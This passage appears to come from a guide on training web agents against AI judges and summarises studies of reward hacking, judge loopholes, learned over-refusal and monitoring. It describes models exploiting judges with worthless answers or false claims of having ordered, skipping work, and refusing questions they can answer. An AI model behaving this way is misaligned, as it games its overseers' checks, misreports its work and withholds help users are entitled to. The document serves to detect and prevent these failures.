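A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and training usually exploits only one or two of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that a simple product predicts which one comes first:

exposure = how often the untrained model produces the pattern × how often the judge passes it

One team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems against seven judges. The team studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket or a claim of correctness with no working. The untrained model almost never wrote such answers (19 in 174,760 responses), so the team taught it to write each kind at a low rate. A hidden answer checker, which did not affect the reward, recorded when the model began exploiting the judges.

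The model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the one the judge passed most often came first in six. Six more runs, with two patterns each, also matched predictions the team had recorded beforehand.

Several other results are useful to a designer:

- Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. An accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage there that it had on easy ones, for the reason given in the example of eight runs.
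- Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the other in only one. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to safety in training.
- When the team blocked the pattern that had come first, exploitation of some other pattern began only 10 to 20 training steps later than before.

This is good evidence about one small model, but the patterns were artificially common and the tasks had nothing to do with the web. Ordinary mistakes by a web agent may be more dangerous than a lone bracket, because the agent already makes them often. With invented rates for the cable task, the calculation might look like this:

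| Mistake | Agent makes it | Judge passes it | Rewarded mistakes per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the old office selected | 30% | 40% | 120 |
| Buys an adapter instead of a cable | 5% | 20% | 10 |
| Claims to have ordered without ordering | 2% | 90% | 18 |

The judge is worst at catching false claims, but the designer should fix the address check first.

### Which errors the agent inherits

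Some of a judge's errors affect only the tasks in the training set, while others spread to other tasks. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, separated the two kinds in 814 training runs. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered factual questions from memory, earning 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Various judges decided which answers were correct.

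The model memorised each wrong answer that the judge passed, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Lenient judges still did harm, because models trained on their scores didn't learn to admit when they didn't know an answer. One such model gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for a model trained on the real answers.

A judge's errors about a whole category of questions spread much further. In a training set of 750 questions, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 12 that asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. A strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the former-state questions outside the training set whose answers it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer to 94% of the questions it had refused, so it hadn't forgotten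 the capitals.

Yue and Vance also changed only those 12 verdicts by hand, using a less strict set of rewards. The model refused 5% of the capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges rejected the same answers. The problem didn't show up in accuracy or the overall refusal rate.

A web agent might behave the same way. If a judge fails guest purchases because they don't appear in an account's order history, the agent might stop using guest checkout on every site, even though it can. The study doesn't test this, and Yue and Vance caution that their results may not extend to open-ended tasks. They did find that the form of an answer easily carries over to new questions. In all eight runs, models trained with judges that favoured long answers also wrote long answers to new questions. Skipping the address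 page could plausibly carry over too, because an agent can do it in any shop, which makes it more like the form of an answer than a fact.

### Why random errors do less harm

Training can work even when the judge is often wrong. ZeroGUI's agents improved although nearly four in ten of the rewarded runs in its labelled sample were failures. Yue and Vance cite Shao and colleagues (2025), who found some gains even with random or incorrect rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) titled their study of noisy rewards *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*.

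A short calculation explains why this is possible. Suppose a behaviour really succeeds with probability q, and the judge has recall t and false positive rate f for every kind of run. The average reward is:

tq + f(1 − q) = f + (t − f)q

As long as the judge's recall t is greater than its false positive rate f, a behaviour that succeeds more often earns more reward on average, but the judge's errors shrink the difference between good and bad behaviour. With a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 22%, the difference shrinks to 63% of its true size, and detecting it equally well takes roughly two and a half to three times as many runs.

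Systematic errors break the assumption that f is the same for every behaviour. Suppose checking the address raises real success from 30% to 60%, and that a second judge passes 90% of orders sent to the wrong address but is otherwise identical:

| | Agent checks the address | Agent skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 60% | 30% |
| Average reward with random errors | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Average reward if the judge overlooks addresses | 0.60 | 0.89 |

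(The last figure assumes that every failure of the careless agent is a wrong address.) More training runs make this worse, because they give the program stronger evidence that carelessness earns higher scores.

Yue and Vance's experiments show the difference. Two moderately strict judges caused Llama to refuse 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals. When the researchers spread the same number of rejections at random, Llama refused only 4–5%. They also built a judge that passed an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. The model learned to give those answers in training, but on new questions the judge passed its wrong answers no more often than chance.

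Random errors can still do harm. On one dataset, grading against the answer key rejected 37–39% of correct answers because their wording didn't match. After training on these scores, Llama refused 70% of new questions and scored slightly below its untrained version, and four of six Qwen models refused everything. The cause is that refusing always earns 0.5. If 70% of a model's answers are right but the judge accepts only 62% of the right ones, answering earns 0.43 on average, so refusing is the better choice. Rewarding a shopping agent for stopping or asking the user could create the same problem.

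### What to monitor

Two checks on the judge should come before training. Yue and Vance recommend having the judge score answers known to be right and counting the rejections by category, which for a web agent might be guest purchases, saved addresses, messages and deletions. The exposure calculation checks for false positives. Both checks need only runs by the untrained agent, so they take little compute compared with a failed training run.

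During training, the most important measure is the gap between judged and real success. The developer sets aside tasks that the agent never trains on, runs the agent on them at regular intervals, and has people label the results without seeing the judge's verdicts. If π is the real success rate, the gap is:

judged success − real success = (1 − π)f − π(1 − t)

For a judge with 85% recall and a 22% false positive rate, training could go like this:

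| | Judge passes | People pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 30% | 11 points |
| Later, if the agent is really improving | 54% | 50% | 4 points |
| Later, if it is exploiting the judge | 75% | 35% | 40 points |

The gap should shrink as the agent improves, because there are fewer failures for the judge to pass. A growing gap means the judge's error rates are getting worse on this agent's runs. In the last row, the judged score is highest, but the false positive rate has risen to about 70%.

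False positives and false negatives can cancel out, so the developer should also track precision. If people label 100 runs the judge passed and find that it was right about 90, its true precision is probably between 83% and 94%. A later fall to 70 out of 100 would be a clear warning, but a fall to 85 could be chance. Breaking these results down by category takes more labels but may reveal a problem like the one with the former-state capitals.

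A second judge can cover many more runs than people can. It should use a different model and preferably different evidence, such as the site's database instead of screenshots. Its scores must stay out of the reward, or the agent will learn to satisfy both judges. Runs on which the two judges disagree are good candidates for human review. People still need to review a random sample as well, since judges often make the same mistakes.

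Simple behavioural measures can give an early warning:

- the length of runs and of the agent's messages
- the share of actions that leave the page unchanged
- the number of orders, messages and deletions per task
- how often the agent stops or asks the user, by category

None of these is conclusive. For example, SmartSnap's runs became shorter during training, which Cai and colleagues interpret as efficiency, but in Zhao and colleagues' study the model's answers became shorter because it had stopped doing the work. Researchers can use human labels to distinguish efficiency from skipped work.

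Lyu and colleagues tested the model on held-out problems every ten training steps, and counted exploitation as having started when the rate of exploitation rose by more than five percentage points in two consecutive tests. A developer who sees such a rise should return to a version of the model from before it began, correct the judge, and recalculate exposure before continuing. Blocking only the exploit that people have noticed is unlikely to work for long, since the model in Lyu and colleagues' tests soon found another.
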